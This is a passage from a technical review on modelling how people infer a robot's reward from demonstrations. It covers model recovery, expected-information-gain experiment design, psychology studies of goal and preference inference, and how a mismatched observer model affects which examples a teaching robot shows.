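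Suppose the robot instead shows the first detour five times. This is a poor lesson. The exact observer learns nothing from the four repeats, and the reward-based observer becomes 79% sure that the penalty is 5. But the two observers now disagree strongly about the four-action patch.

| Examples shown | Question | Exact, 40% guessing | Reward-based, λ = 0.54 | Information per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
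| First detour, once | Two-action detour | 80% | 80% | 0 bits |
| First detour, once | Four-action detour | 50% | 46% | 0.001 bits |
| First detour, once | Free detour | 80% | 100% | 0.11 bits |
| Both examples, five times each | Two-action detour | 80% | 82% | 0.001 bits |
| First detour, five times | Four-action detour | 50% | 79% | 0.07 bits |

The general reason is that a good lesson leads as many kinds of learner as possible to the truth, and learners who have all reached the truth answer alike. Data from a successful teaching experiment are therefore often a poor basis for deciding which observer model is right. A study meant to compare observers needs some examples that no robot would choose for teaching, and it should correct the resulting misconceptions before people leave. (The same simulated learners can also measure what happens when a robot plans its lessons for the wrong kind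 of observer, but that is a test of teaching and not of recovery.)

### Choosing the questions on which models disagree

The last column of the table uses a standard measure of a design's value, expected information gain. Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning*, use it to design experiments automatically. If M is the model, y an answer and d the design (here the examples and the question), the gain is

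U(d) = E[ log₂ ( p(M | y, d) / p(M) ) ]

where the average runs over the models and the answers they would produce. With two equally probable models, the most a study can deliver is 1 bit, which is certainty about which is right. If both models predict the same answers, the gain is 0 however many people take part.

A researcher can choose the best designs before the study starts or choose each one based on the answers so far. In adaptive design, the researcher keeps a running probability for each model, finds the design with the highest expected gain, collects an answer, updates the probabilities and repeats. If the two delivery observers start out equally probable, a yes to the free detour raises the probability of the reward-based observer from 50% to 56%, and a no reduces it to zero. The search has to consider examples and questions together, because each example changes what the person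 believes and therefore which question comes next. *Online simulator-based experimental design for cognitive model selection* (2023) compares designs in a toy problem with two models that differ in the sign of one quantity. A well-chosen design separated the models after a single trial, whereas randomly chosen designs were uninformative.

Valentin and colleagues tested optimized designs on three models of how people choose among slot machines. Earlier studies usually drew each machine's chance of paying out at random. The optimized study had one block in which two machines never paid and the third paid 60% of the time, and another in which two machines always paid and the third never did. Winning in the second block takes no skill, but the block shows whether someone sticks with a winning machine or alternates between two equally good ones, a difference that random payouts obscure. In simulations,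 the optimized designs identified the true model considerably more often than the usual ones.

The models assigned to 326 real people depended on the experimental design. The usual designs assigned 51% of people to a model that switches between exploring and exploiting what it has learned, and 14% to one that mostly picks the best-looking machine with some tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. With the optimized designs, the shares were 18% and 45%. Valentin and colleagues suggest that people may adapt their strategy to the environment, which none of the three models allows. Recovery on simulated data can't reveal this problem, because the simulations assume that one of the candidates is true. The danger is greater in adaptive studies, which may keep choosing questions that are useful only if one of the models is right. Valentin and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the designs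 varied. For the delivery robot, that would mean asking a few questions that are uninformative according to the current models.

An environment with high expected information gain doesn't guarantee good recovery. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, simulated planners who look one, two or three steps ahead while searching a branching tree for rewards. With a two-level tree, the planners' behavior gave no information about how far they looked ahead, and recovery stayed at the chance level of one in three. The six-level tree had the highest expected gain, but in their main test, exact inference recovered all three planners with the five-level tree and only two with the six-level tree. Expected gain measures the average fall in uncertainty, which can be large even if two of the planners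 remain hard to tell apart.

### When the winner can't produce the behavior

Model recovery shows whether a comparison can tell the candidate models apart, but not whether any of them describes people well. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017) argue that a model should also be simulated on its own and rejected if it can't generate the effect of interest, however well it scores. In their example, retold by Wilson and Collins, a simulated learner chooses between two options, and partway through, the good option becomes the bad one. One candidate model repeats a choice after a reward and switches after a loss. The other tends to repeat past choices. This second model fits better by every score because the learner's choices come in long runs. But it ignores rewards, so when it runs on its own it never switches to the option that has become good.

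The score is misleading because the fitting procedure gives the model the learner's actual previous choices before each prediction, so a habit model can benefit from the learner's success. The same could happen in a study that asks people about the delivery robot after every example. A model in which people repeat their last answer could score well, although its own answers would never respond to anything the robot did. Simulating it from the start of the session, without people's answers, would expose the problem. A model that behaves better in simulation shouldn't be accepted by default, though, because its lower score is a sign that it leaves out something real, such as the learner's tendency to repeat choices.

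### A confusion matrix from people

Simulated data show what an analysis can do in the best case. With people, researchers rarely know the true answer, but they can get close by telling people what to believe. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, did this to find out whether a robot could work out someone's view of it from the way they move. Online participants steered a character across a small grid to a goal and had to avoid a virtual robot on the way. The robot followed one of four strategies:

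- Stationary: it stayed still.
- Random: it moved at random.
- Fixed-goal: it headed for the place where the participant had started.
- Chasing: it pursued the participant.

Before each set of five trials, participants read which strategy the robot would use, did a practice trial and had to predict the robot's next move correctly. Brooks and Szafir assumed that people plan their route around what they expect the robot to do and usually choose the better move. They then found which of the four expectations made the observed route most probable. They set the reward for reaching the goal, the penalty for a move and the discount on later rewards using data from 10 participants, and tested the method on the other 92.

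The method named the right strategy for 45.2% of the routes and had it in its top two for 78.5%, compared with 25% and 50% by chance. For each strategy, the method's most common answer was the correct one. Most errors confused the stationary robot with the fixed-goal robot, or the random robot with the chasing robot. Brooks and Szafir think this happens because people can safely pass close to a robot that stays still or follows a known path, but keep away from one that might hit them. If so, the routes mostly show whether people think the robot is safe.

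A method that could only tell safe from unsafe robots, and guessed between the two strategies in each pair, would be right 50% of the time and always have the right strategy in its top two. Brooks and Szafir's method did worse on both measures, so it also made mistakes that the pairs don't explain. Some participants may not have acted on what they had read, or may have cared more about collisions than the single fitted reward allowed. Simulating players who follow the model exactly could help narrow down the cause. If they were also hard to classify, the problem would be the grid, and a task in which safe robots call for different routes would help. If they were easy to classify, the problem would be the model of people.

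### Which published studies report recovery

Among studies that fit models of how people infer what someone else wants, *Inferring Hidden Motives* reports the most detailed recovery check. Its participants predicted how others would divide money. The study simulated 945 pairs of a chooser and a predictor over 24 rounds, and the fitted values of the predictor's initial belief about the chooser's altruism correlated at 0.89 with the true values. The model in that check has only two motives, self-interest and altruism. The study describes people's own choices with a seven-parameter form, so it also ran recovery simulations for models with one to nine parameters.

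According to the same study, its fitted temperature still mixes people's belief about the chooser's randomness with the randomness of their own predictions, because the games were too short to estimate the two separately. These checks also cover only parameters, so they don't show whether the comparison would have picked one of the study's thousands of rival models if people had reasoned as that model describes.

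*The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, a study of people who learn partly by watching a demonstrator, reports that the parameters of its winning model can be properly identified. Brooks and Szafir report no recovery check on simulated players, although their labeled data from people partly serve the same purpose. Huang and colleagues chose the parameters of their driving observers without fitting them to people's responses, so they had no fitted values to recover.

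*The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a study of how people revise their beliefs when working with AI, is a useful precedent for checking recovery in short experiments. Each participant gave only 10 answers per task, and different models can produce similar sequences of that length. The study therefore simulated 25 such sequences from each candidate model and used the results to decide which differences between models could be interpreted. With only 25 simulations, a recovery rate near 50% would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, but adding more takes almost no compute.

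Checking model recovery matters most when a model comparison supports a claim about how people think. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* found by formal model comparison that people who watched others play slot machines inferred the rewards and did not simply copy the choices. To judge that result, it would help to know how often the comparison misclassifies simulated copiers in the same task as inferring rewards. If it rarely does, the result is good evidence against copying.

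## What comparisons have found about how people infer goals and rewards

Most of the evidence on how people infer an agent's aims comes from psychology experiments about cartoon characters, imaginary shoppers and slot-machine players. On the whole, it favors models in which the observer infers a goal or reward over models in which the observer relies on simple cues or copies what they saw. The evidence for choosing between models of exact and approximate inference is much weaker, because few of these experiments included a question for which the two make different predictions.

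### Guessing where a character is going

Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a walled room, 17 squares wide and nine high, with three possible goals marked A, B and C. (The cover story was that scientists had filmed aliens.) Each animation paused partway, and people rated how likely each goal was. There were four candidate models:

- Fixed goal: the agent heads for one goal throughout.
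- Changing goal: the agent may switch goals on the way.
- Stopover: the agent has one final goal but may want to pass through another square first.
- Last move: the goal is probably whatever the agent has just moved toward.

The first three models assume that the agent usually takes the most efficient step toward its goal, and a parameter β sets how reliably it does so. The last-move model is a version of the changing-goal model in which the agent is free to switch goals after every step, so only its latest move is relevant to inferring its goal.

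Two more experiments used the same kind of display. In one, 16 people saw a longer path and judged where the agent had been heading at an earlier point. In the other, 23 people saw up to four complete paths by one agent and rated which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. This second task is close to what a robot's observers have to do. The table gives the cross-validated correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings.

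| Model | Goal so far | Goal in hindsight | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Stopover | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the last-move model fit almost as well as the best model, because an agent is usually still heading where it was heading earlier. The difference in fit comes from a few displays where the two models' predictions differ. In one, the agent had gone around a wall that had a gap in it. Its latest moves suited goals A and B equally, so the last-move model gave them about equal probability, but people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. An agent heading for B would have gone through the gap. People were reasoning from a route the agent didn't take, just as an observer of the delivery robot learns about mud from the direct route it avoided.

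The best model depended on the task. When an agent repeatedly made a detour through the same square, people expected it to do so again from a new starting point, and only the stopover model predicted this. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model attributed the detours to changes of mind, so it predicted more arbitrary ones.

Baker and colleagues suggest that people infer what kind of goals the agents have from the whole set of animations. To check whether this would be reasonable, they computed how probable each experiment's animations were under each model, without using anyone's ratings. In all three experiments, the model that made the animations most probable also best matched people's ratings. An observer model that fits people in one setting could therefore fail in another because the agent behaves differently there.

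For the route predictions, Baker and colleagues standardized each model's log odds before comparing them with the ratings, so the score doesn't penalize overconfidence or underconfidence. This limitation matters for robots because exact and approximate observers differ mainly in confidence.

### Inferring preferences from choices

Inferring a robot's reward weights is more like inferring a person's tastes than inferring where they are going. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) gave 85 students 47 cards, each showing some bags of candy and which bag somebody had taken. The students ranked the cards by how strongly the choice suggested that this person liked candy X. Taking X over four other single candies is strong evidence, but taking a bag with X and three other candies over a single candy is weak evidence, because almost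 anyone would prefer four candies to one. For about half the students, the items were electric shocks instead, and the question was how well the person tolerated shock X.

The observer model gives each candy a value, adds up the values in each bag to get U, and assumes that the person takes bag j with probability

exp(U_j) / Σ_k exp(U_k)

Jern and colleagues' model is the rescaled exponential observer that judges by reward, with λ fixed at 1. They used the same bell-shaped prior for every candy, fitted no parameters to the rankings, and ordered the cards by the average inferred value of X. The rank correlation between this order and the students' average ranking was 0.98 for candy and 0.90 for shocks.

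Two simplified models did much worse, which shows that both parts of Bayes' rule matter. One ordered the cards by how probable the choice would be if X were the person's favorite, and its correlation for candy was −0.51. It fails when there is only one bag, because the person is then certain to take it whether they like X or not. The other ordered the cards by how surprising the choice was overall and had a correlation of 0.74. It fails when X is in every bag, because the choice can then be surprising without revealing anything about X.

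Social psychologists had proposed instead that people judge preferences from features of the choice, such as how many options the person passed up. Jern and colleagues listed ten such features, fitted their weights on some of the cards and predicted the rest, over 500 random splits. The correlations on the held-out cards averaged 0.77 for candy and 0.69 for shocks, compared with 0.98 and 0.90 for the inference model on the same cards. A version of the feature model that discourages large weights did better than the original, with 0.85 and 0.88.

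So for shocks, a list of features did nearly as well as the inference model. A single feature did better than the model for 21 of the 39 students who ranked shocks, whereas even all ten features together did worse than the model for 13 of the 41 who ranked candy. The features had an advantage, because Jern and colleagues picked the best ones for each student after seeing that student's ranking. Still, the result is a concern for robot teaching, because the delivery robot's reward, like the shocks, is entirely negative.

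The inference model's advantage is clearest when cues conflict. Suppose Lee takes candies X and A over two other pairs, and Rachel takes X over two other single candies. Lee passed up more candies, which suggests a stronger liking for X, but Lee also got A, which suggests a weaker one. Earlier theories couldn't predict which cue should matter more. The inference model slightly favors Rachel as the one who likes X more, as did the 20 people who judged a pair like this online. If every candy is worth either 1 or 2 with equal probability, the model's probability that X is worth 2 is 0.66 for Rachel and 0.65 for Lee.

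### Whether people allow for mistakes

Jern and colleagues also built a model in which the person always takes the best bag, as the exact observer assumes. Its predictions for the 47 cards were nearly the same as the original model's, so the cards cannot distinguish exact from approximate observers. A correlation of 0.98 is therefore no evidence about whether people expect choices to be perfect.

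The study used eight pairs of choices that the always-best model treats as equal evidence. In some pairs, one person makes a choice once and another makes the same choice repeatedly. Thirty online participants judged which of the two people liked X more, on a seven-point scale whose midpoint meant equal evidence. In all eight pairs, the average judgment leaned in the direction the probabilistic model predicted.

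To see why repetition matters, suppose again that each candy is worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, and someone takes X over A. The exact observer rules out only the case in which A is worth more, which raises the probability that X is worth 2 from 0.50 to 0.67. Repeating the choice doesn't change this probability. Under the probabilistic model, one choice raises it to 0.62 and three identical choices raise it to 0.78.

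This is the most direct evidence against the exact observer in these studies, but it concerns choices made by people. A person may take a candy because they want variety or are counting calories, and a repeated choice makes such explanations less likely. Jern and colleagues point out that nobody would expect a person to choose between $10 and $20 probabilistically. People may also not expect probabilistic choices from a robot that plans to maximize a reward. Repeating the delivery robot's first detour before asking about the four-action patch would test this.

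### Copying and inferring

All of these models assume that people look for a reason behind the behavior. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, by Collette and colleagues (2017), tests whether people might just copy the behavior instead. Its 43 participants lay in a brain scanner and watched two players choose among three slot machines, which dispensed the same three foods with different probabilities. Participants never saw which food came out, but they had learned beforehand what each player liked. One player's tastes were similar to the participant's, and the other's were dissimilar. On a third of the trials, participants chose a machine themselves, knowing that they would have to eat a food from one of their choices.

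The inference model uses the player's tastes and choices to infer which machine probably dispenses which food, then chooses according to the participant's own tastes. The imitation model learns only which machines the player tends to choose. Because plain imitation would fail badly when the player's tastes differed from the participant's, Collette and colleagues added a fitted parameter that can reverse the learned preferences. They also tried an imitation model that learns from the machines the player passed up, and a model that infers the player's ranking of the machines without considering the foods.

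Bayesian model selection favored the inference model for the group, and BIC favored it for almost every participant. The choices also look unlike imitation. Someone who reversed the choices of the player with different tastes should pick their own best machine less often, and their worst one more often, than after watching the similar player, with no change for the middle one. Participants picked their best machine equally often after watching either player, but after watching the player with different tastes they picked the worst one more often and the middle one less often.

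Collette and colleagues also checked model recovery, and their comparison rarely misclassified simulated copying as inference or the reverse. The result is therefore good evidence against copying in this task.

The task differs from watching a robot in two ways, however. Participants knew the player's preferences and had to infer what the machines did, whereas people watching a robot can see the environment and have to infer the robot's preferences. Participants were also choosing for themselves, so copying a player with different tastes would have earned them food they disliked. People predicting a robot don't have that problem, because they can often reasonably expect it to repeat itself.

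People seem to combine repeating another person's choices with inferring that person's goal when both strategies are useful. *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* (Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty, 2020) reports two brain-imaging studies of how people switch between the two strategies, the second a preregistered replication of the first. An earlier preprint, *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, describes a model in which the balance depends on how reliably the strategies predict. A 2020 note on the shared brain maps, *Previous action NOT available*, describes a revised version in which imitation depends only on the previous step and the balance depends solely on the reliability of goal inference.

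Mixing strategies like this differs from the hybrid observer in Huang's thesis. At the four-action patch, after one detour, the exact observer gives another detour a probability of 50%, while the exemplar and hybrid observers both give it 100%. An observer that weights goal inference at 80% and copying at 20% gives it 60%. So the four-action question is useful for finding out how people combine inference with memory, although it barely separates the exact and reward-based observers after one detour.

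People may also copy robots more than they copied demonstrators in these tasks. In *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, participants received only abstract information about a demonstrator's choices and did not see the movements. The paper leaves open whether its results would hold if people could watch the action itself, as they do with a robot.

### Examples chosen to teach

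The agents in Baker and colleagues' mazes and in the slot-machine task pursued their own goals, whereas a robot that picks examples for people is trying to teach them.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, modeled the difference. A demonstrator who is only doing a task takes a good route most of the time. One who is showing it considers what an observer would conclude from each possible route x, and favors the routes that point to the true reward weights θ:

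P_show(x | θ) = P(θ | x)^α / Σ_x′ P(θ | x′)^α

Here P(θ | x) is the belief of an observer who thinks the demonstrator is just doing the task. The demonstrator picks routes at random when α = 0 and always picks the most informative route when α is very large.

The same formula applies to a robot that chooses which environment to show. Suppose the delivery robot can show a patch with either a two-action or a four-action detour. Its observer is exact and considers penalties of 1, 3 and 5 equally likely. A robot with a penalty of 5 would go around both patches. Taking the four-action detour would make the observer certain of its penalty, while taking the two-action detour would leave the observer only 50% sure, so with α = 1 it shows the four-action patch two-thirds of the time. A robot with a penalty of 3 leaves the observer 50% sure either way, so it shows each patch half the time.

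Suppose people see the two-action detour and know that the robot is trying to teach them. The odds of a penalty of 3 against 5 are ½ to ⅓, so they assign 3 a probability of 0.6. With a very large α, they become certain that the penalty is 3, because a robot with a penalty of 5 would have shown them the other patch. An observer who doesn't assume the robot is teaching stays at 0.5. An assumption about the robot's motives can therefore change what people learn as much as the choice between exact and approximate observers does.

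Ho and colleagues tested the demonstrator's half of this account. They told 60 online participants which of three squares held a reward. Half earned a bonus for reaching the reward, and the others earned one based on how well a partner, who would see only their moves, did on the task. Participants whose bonus depended on their partner took a route that set their goal apart from the others in an average of 1.8 out of three trials per goal, compared with 1.1 for those whose bonus depended on reaching the reward.

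In a second experiment, another 60 people moved across colored tiles, some of them dangerous. Those showing which tiles were safe sometimes walked back and forth over the safe ones. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others, and earned no less reward. The showing model fitted their behavior better than a standard planning model, while the standard model fitted the others better. A standard learning algorithm that does not account for teaching recovered the true reward better from the routes meant to show it than from the others' routes.

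These results are about people who demonstrate. Ho and colleagues left it to future work to find out whether observers can use a demonstrator's intent to learn more. For a robot, one could test the assumption directly by telling some people that the robot chose the example to teach them and others that it was a random sample of its behavior. After the two-action detour, the exact observer predicts that 50% of the second group will expect a detour at the four-action patch. In the first group, the share should be 40% if people assume α = 1, and close to zero if they assume a very careful teacher. (A robot that shows only its ordinary best routes may also puzzle people who expect a teacher to exaggerate.)

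### What people write about their reasoning

Researchers can also ask people how they reason, as Lage and colleagues did in their study of policy summaries. Narayan required written explanations, and two coders sorted 363 of them into five categories. The finding that 15 of 25 people mainly reasoned about rewards is based on this coding.

The coders both read 72 of the explanations and agreed on 78% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.63, which implies that they would have agreed about 41% of the time by chance. The coding is therefore informative but imprecise. Each person wrote about 15 explanations and Narayan classed people by their most common type, so a few coding errors probably didn't change many classifications.

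Narayan concludes that explanations about rewards were common enough to validate the assumption that people infer a reward from a robot's behavior. This seems too strong. A coded explanation doesn't assign a probability to any answer, so it can't raise or lower a model's likelihood. One participant wrote that "grabbing green would significantly increase the distance taken" to the goal and so wasn't worth it. Someone could have written that after comparing just those two routes, without estimating what green is worth in general. Another participant reported "testing my theory of green's value", which sounds like trying one hypothesis at a time, and none of the observer models works that way.

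The groups are also small. If 15 of 25 people reason mainly about rewards, the share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 77%. Narayan found that people who reasoned about rewards generally did better on the tests than the others. But the comparison relevant to the exemplar observer, between people who reason about rewards and people who remember examples, has only two people in the second group. Only 18 of the 25 returned for the delayed test.

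The better scores also don't show that reasoning about rewards helps people learn. Narayan allows that people who lean toward such reasoning may just be better at predicting the robot. Better learning might also produce better explanations. Someone who has worked out the penalty for mud can use it to justify a route, while someone who hasn't may only be able to write that they followed the last demonstration. Differences in effort could produce the same pattern. Narayan notes that some participants gave brief and sometimes nonsensical explanations, and they may have put little thought into their routes too.

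The study's data allow a better test, because the same people also predicted the robot's routes. One could fit the reward-based and exemplar observers to each person's route predictions and check whether the better-fitting model matches what that person wrote. A match would support both the coding and the models, but the test would need many more than two people who rely on examples.

### From a few goals to a robot's trade-offs

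In Baker and colleagues' mazes, the agent wants to reach one of a few places, and one step in the wrong direction can show that it isn't heading for B. A robot's reward is a set of trade-offs on a continuous scale, so inferring it may call for a different kind of reasoning. To learn from the delivery robot's detour, people have to count the extra actions and weigh them against the mud, and they may do that badly even if they are good at inferring destinations. In Narayan's study, people gave significantly more optimal answers on the immediate test for a taxi robot than for a skateboard robot, whose rewards and penalties were more finely balanced.

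The candy experiments are closer to the robot's case because the values of candies are continuous and add up. But people can see everything in a bag at a glance, whereas they have to work out how many actions a route takes. *Inferring Hidden Motives*, in which people learned how much someone cares about others relative to themselves, also involves a trade-off, though between motives that everybody knows from their own life, and people may rely on that experience. Jern and colleagues suggest that people's expectations about what others like may start from their own preferences. Such expectations may be a poor guide to a robot, which is one reason to disguise mud as an arbitrary colored shape, as Lee and colleagues did. However, the disguise also removes expectations people would have about a real delivery robot. The closest tests of the observer models are teaching experiments with robots,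 such as Huang and colleagues' driving study.

Parameters don't carry over easily either, even between similar experiments. The best-fitting β for Baker and colleagues' winning models was 2 in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. If we use these values as λ in the rescaled exponential observer that judges by reward, the delivery robot's first detour lowers the observer's belief that the mud penalty is 1 from 33% to 6%, 21% and 0.3% respectively. The comparison is only rough, because β applies to each step and λ to a whole route. With λ at 0.5, the observer would still find the wrong penalty plausible, while at 5 it would reason almost like the exact observer.

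Baker and colleagues offer some explanations for these differences. In the second experiment, they had told people that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decide where to go, and the task was probably harder. In the third, the paths were less erratic. If people adjust their tolerance for error to the agent they are watching, λ isn't a fixed trait of the observer. Someone watching a robot that always takes its best route may allow for mistakes at first and gradually stop. A single λ fitted to the whole session would then understate their tolerance at the start and overstate it at the end.

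## Why the best-fitting model need not choose the best examples

Suppose a researcher has compared the observer models and found the one that best predicts people's answers. It seems obvious that the robot should use that model to choose its examples. The argument runs as follows:

1. An observer model predicts what people will believe after seeing any set of examples.
2. The robot searches the possible sets and shows the one with the best predicted result.
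3. So a more accurate model leads the robot to a better set.

Using the best-fitting model to choose examples works if that model is perfect. But every candidate is wrong to some degree, and a model that is less wrong on average can still choose worse examples.

### Why a search magnifies small errors

A model that fits what people learn from the example sets in a study may still be wrong about the sets a robot would pick. The simulated highway in Huang's thesis has 21,216 possible environments, and in two-thirds of them the car reaches its goal without dealing with another car. A study that showed people random drives would mostly measure what they learn from these uneventful ones. A robot choosing examples to teach people would skip them and show merges, tailgaters and slow cars ahead, perhaps ten in a row.

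The search also favors sets that the model overrates. Suppose a robot can choose among 100 sets, each of which would leave people 60% sure of the true reward, and the model's predictions are typically off by 10 percentage points in either direction. The highest prediction will be about 85%, but that set will still leave people only 60% sure. If some sets were better than others, the robot would often choose an overrated set over a better one.

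For teaching, then, the model has to rank the best sets correctly, and average accuracy is a poor guide to that. If a model underrates every set by 10 points, the robot still picks the best set because the order hasn't changed. Suppose another model is exactly right about 99 sets but predicts that the last one, from which people learn nothing, will make them certain of the truth. Its average error is less than 1 point, so it would be chosen in most model comparisons, but a robot that uses it will show everybody the useless set.

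### Two models, one lesson

Models that differ in fit may also choose the same examples. Suppose the delivery robot, whose true mud penalty m is 3, can show single mud patches where the detour takes zero, two, four or six extra actions. If it plans for the exact observer, it chooses the two familiar examples, taking the two-action detour and refusing the four-action one. These make the observer certain of m, so the search stops.

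If the robot plans for the reward-based observer (rescaled, with λ = 1), it starts with the same two examples, because they lie closest to the true penalty on either side. But this observer then gives the truth a probability of only 0.51, so the search continues, alternating between the same two examples. The probability is 0.69 once the robot has shown both twice, and 0.95 once it has shown both five times and reached Huang and colleagues' limit of ten. The choice between the two models therefore affects how many examples the robot shows, but not which ones.

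To say what such a disagreement costs, write V_M(X) for the result that a learner of type M reaches after the examples X, such as the probability given to the true weights. Let X_M be the best examples for that learner and X_A the best examples according to the model the robot assumes. Then

loss = V_M(X_M) − V_M(X_A)

Both terms of the loss are computed using the true learner, not the assumed model's own forecast. The loss is zero whenever the two models choose the same examples, even if they fit people's answers very differently.

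| True learner | Learner the robot assumes | Examples shown | True learner's belief in m = 3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Exact | Reward-based | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward-based | Exact | 2 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Reward-based | Reward-based | 10 | 0.95 | 0 |

Mistaking a quick learner for a slow one wastes eight examples, while the opposite mistake leaves the slow learner barely half sure.

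Even the loss of 0.44 depends on the goal of the teaching. After two examples, the reward-based learner assigns a 76% probability to the robot taking a two-action detour, and the same probability to it refusing a four-action detour. A learner who always answers with the more probable option will predict the robot correctly at every patch, so the loss in predictions is zero. But someone who chooses each answer with the probability they assign to it will be wrong about 24% of the time on those two kinds of patch, compared with about 2% after ten examples.

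Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, found a similar pattern for a learner who is learning a rule that sorts things into two categories. Every candidate rule starts with a score, and each example that contradicts a rule multiplies its score by 1 − η. With η = 1, the learner discards contradicted rules at once, like the exact observer. With η = 0.5, a rule's score falls below a thousandth of its starting value only after ten contrary examples.

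They proved that if the teacher's estimate of each starting score is within 20% of the truth, the learner's final error is at most 1.5 times the teacher's target. There is no such guarantee for the learning rate η. However small the teacher's mistake about η, there are tasks where the learner ends up wrong at least half the time. These are worst cases, but in simulated lessons on telling moths from butterflies, a teacher who overestimated η could still leave the learner with a high error, and one who underestimated it could show far too many images.

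Devidze and colleagues traced most of the failures to stopping at the wrong time rather than to misjudging which examples were useful. They propose measuring the learner's actual progress and stopping when it is good enough. The delivery robot could likewise alternate its two examples until a person's predictions are correct, without knowing which observer model describes that person.

### Simulated drivers

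The delivery robot has few examples to choose from. If it had more, a wrong model could change which examples it shows as well as how many. Huang tested this by teaching simulated learners the driving style of a car, with 1,000 candidate rewards. Of the six kinds of learner, one followed the exact observer and five followed the approximate ones. Each received seven lessons, one planned for each kind of learner and one made of random drives. Huang then computed the probability each learner gave to the true weights.

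Each learner did best with its own lesson, as expected, since that lesson was chosen to maximize its performance. The exact learner learned the true weights from all seven lessons, including the random one. The other five learned very little from the random lesson. The two lessons planned for learners who judge by path worked best across different learners. This may be because a path-based learner rejects a reward only if it would lead to visibly different driving, so its lesson needs examples with large differences, which other learners can also use. Comparing the models by fit would not have revealed this advantage, because all five approximate models correlated about equally weakly with people's ratings.

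All of these learners considered the same five features as the car: distance to the other car, acceleration, change from the initial speed, turning, and distance to the goal. When Huang simulated learners who ignored acceleration or turning, every lesson became much less effective. A learner who doesn't notice acceleration can't explain why the car brakes gently, and may attribute the gentle braking to something else. In half of the environments used in the lessons, the car's route was no longer the best one under the correct weights for the remaining features. An exact learner therefore ruled out those weights, and almost no lesson could teach that learner.

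Choosing examples using the correct model of how people update their beliefs no longer guaranteed the best lesson either. Researchers can't detect the most harmful mistake here if they tell participants which features matter.

Learners who considered a feature that the car ignored did as well as learners with the right features. But Huang counted them as successful whatever weight they gave the extra feature. Someone who wrongly thinks the car avoids turning would pass this test and could still mispredict its route.

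Finally, Huang doubled or halved the tolerance τ or the reliability λ, which made the approximate learners more or less cautious than the robot assumed. The more cautious learners learned almost nothing from any lesson. The less cautious ones did well with all the lessons planned for approximate observers who judge by reward or by path, but not with the random lesson or the single drive planned for the exact observer.

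Huang's result is weaker evidence than it seems that the robot should always assume a slow learner, although the delivery robot and the moths also support that conclusion. The result gives only the second term of the loss, which is what the cautious learners believed after lessons planned for a different kind of learner. They might have learned just as little from the best possible lesson of ten examples, in which case planning with the wrong model did them no harm.

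### Learners who copy

Huang's learners all infer a reward. Lage and colleagues tested both a reward-inferring learner and an exemplar learner, giving each one examples chosen for its own kind and examples chosen for the other. After seeing the examples, the learner had to predict the policy's actions in other situations. The three settings were a 9-by-9 grid of colored squares, a small Pac-Man game, and a simulator of HIV treatment in which a policy decides which of two drugs to give.

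The table gives the results for the examples that people later saw. The main figure is the share of correct predictions on the nine test situations, and the figure in parentheses is the share on all the situations not among the examples.

| Setting | Examples chosen for | Exemplar learner | Reward-inferring learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Exemplar learner | 0.67 (0.89) | 0.33 (0.44) |
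| HIV treatment | Reward-inferring learner | 0.33 (0.76) | 0.78 (0.91) |
| Grid | Exemplar learner | 0.78 (0.63) | 0.22 (0.20) |
| Grid | Reward-inferring learner | 0.11 (0.24) | 1.00 (0.91) |

On the test situations, learners who got the right kind of lesson scored between 0.67 and 1.0, and those who got the wrong kind scored between 0.11 and 0.33. Random guessing would score 0.25 for HIV treatment and 0.20 for the grid, so learners learned almost nothing from the wrong kind of lesson.

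The figures in parentheses call for some caution. Lage and colleagues picked the examples and test situations so that matched learners would do well and mismatched ones badly, because they wanted to see whether people showed the same difference. In the HIV setting, the wrong lesson cost the exemplar learner 0.34 on the nine test situations but only 0.13 over all of them. (When they tried the lessons on people, the choice of lesson made a clear difference for HIV treatment but not for the grid.)

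The full set of simulations also had exceptions. In Pac-Man, the reward-inferring learner did about as well with examples chosen for the exemplar learner as with those chosen for it. In the HIV setting, after one lesson chosen for reward-inferring learners, the exemplar learner mispredicted many individual treatments, but the treatments it predicted would have worked almost as well as the real ones. As with the delivery robot, the loss from using examples chosen for a different learner depends on whether the goal is to predict each action or to understand what the actions achieve.

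*Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019), an earlier simulation study by the same researchers, found no lesson for the grid that worked for both kinds of learner. For Pac-Man and HIV treatment, how much a mismatch hurt depended on the lesson, including details such as the length of each example. In Pac-Man, two-step examples taught the exemplar learner more than longer ones did, although the robot had chosen all of them for a reward-inferrer.

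A robot that is unsure who is watching could therefore look for a lesson that works tolerably for everyone. One way is to choose the examples X that maximize the average

Σ_M P(M) · V_M(X)

where P(M) is the probability that a person learns like model M. A model comparison is then useful for its estimate of how common each kind of learner is, and not only for naming a winner. If the delivery robot thought that a learner was equally likely to be exact or reward-based, two examples would produce an average belief in the truth of 0.76, and ten would produce 0.98.

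### When the robot is the learner

Researchers have studied the same question in reverse, with a robot that infers a person's reward from the person's behavior. The robot needs a model of how people behave, and the question is whether a model that predicts behavior better also leads to better inferences.

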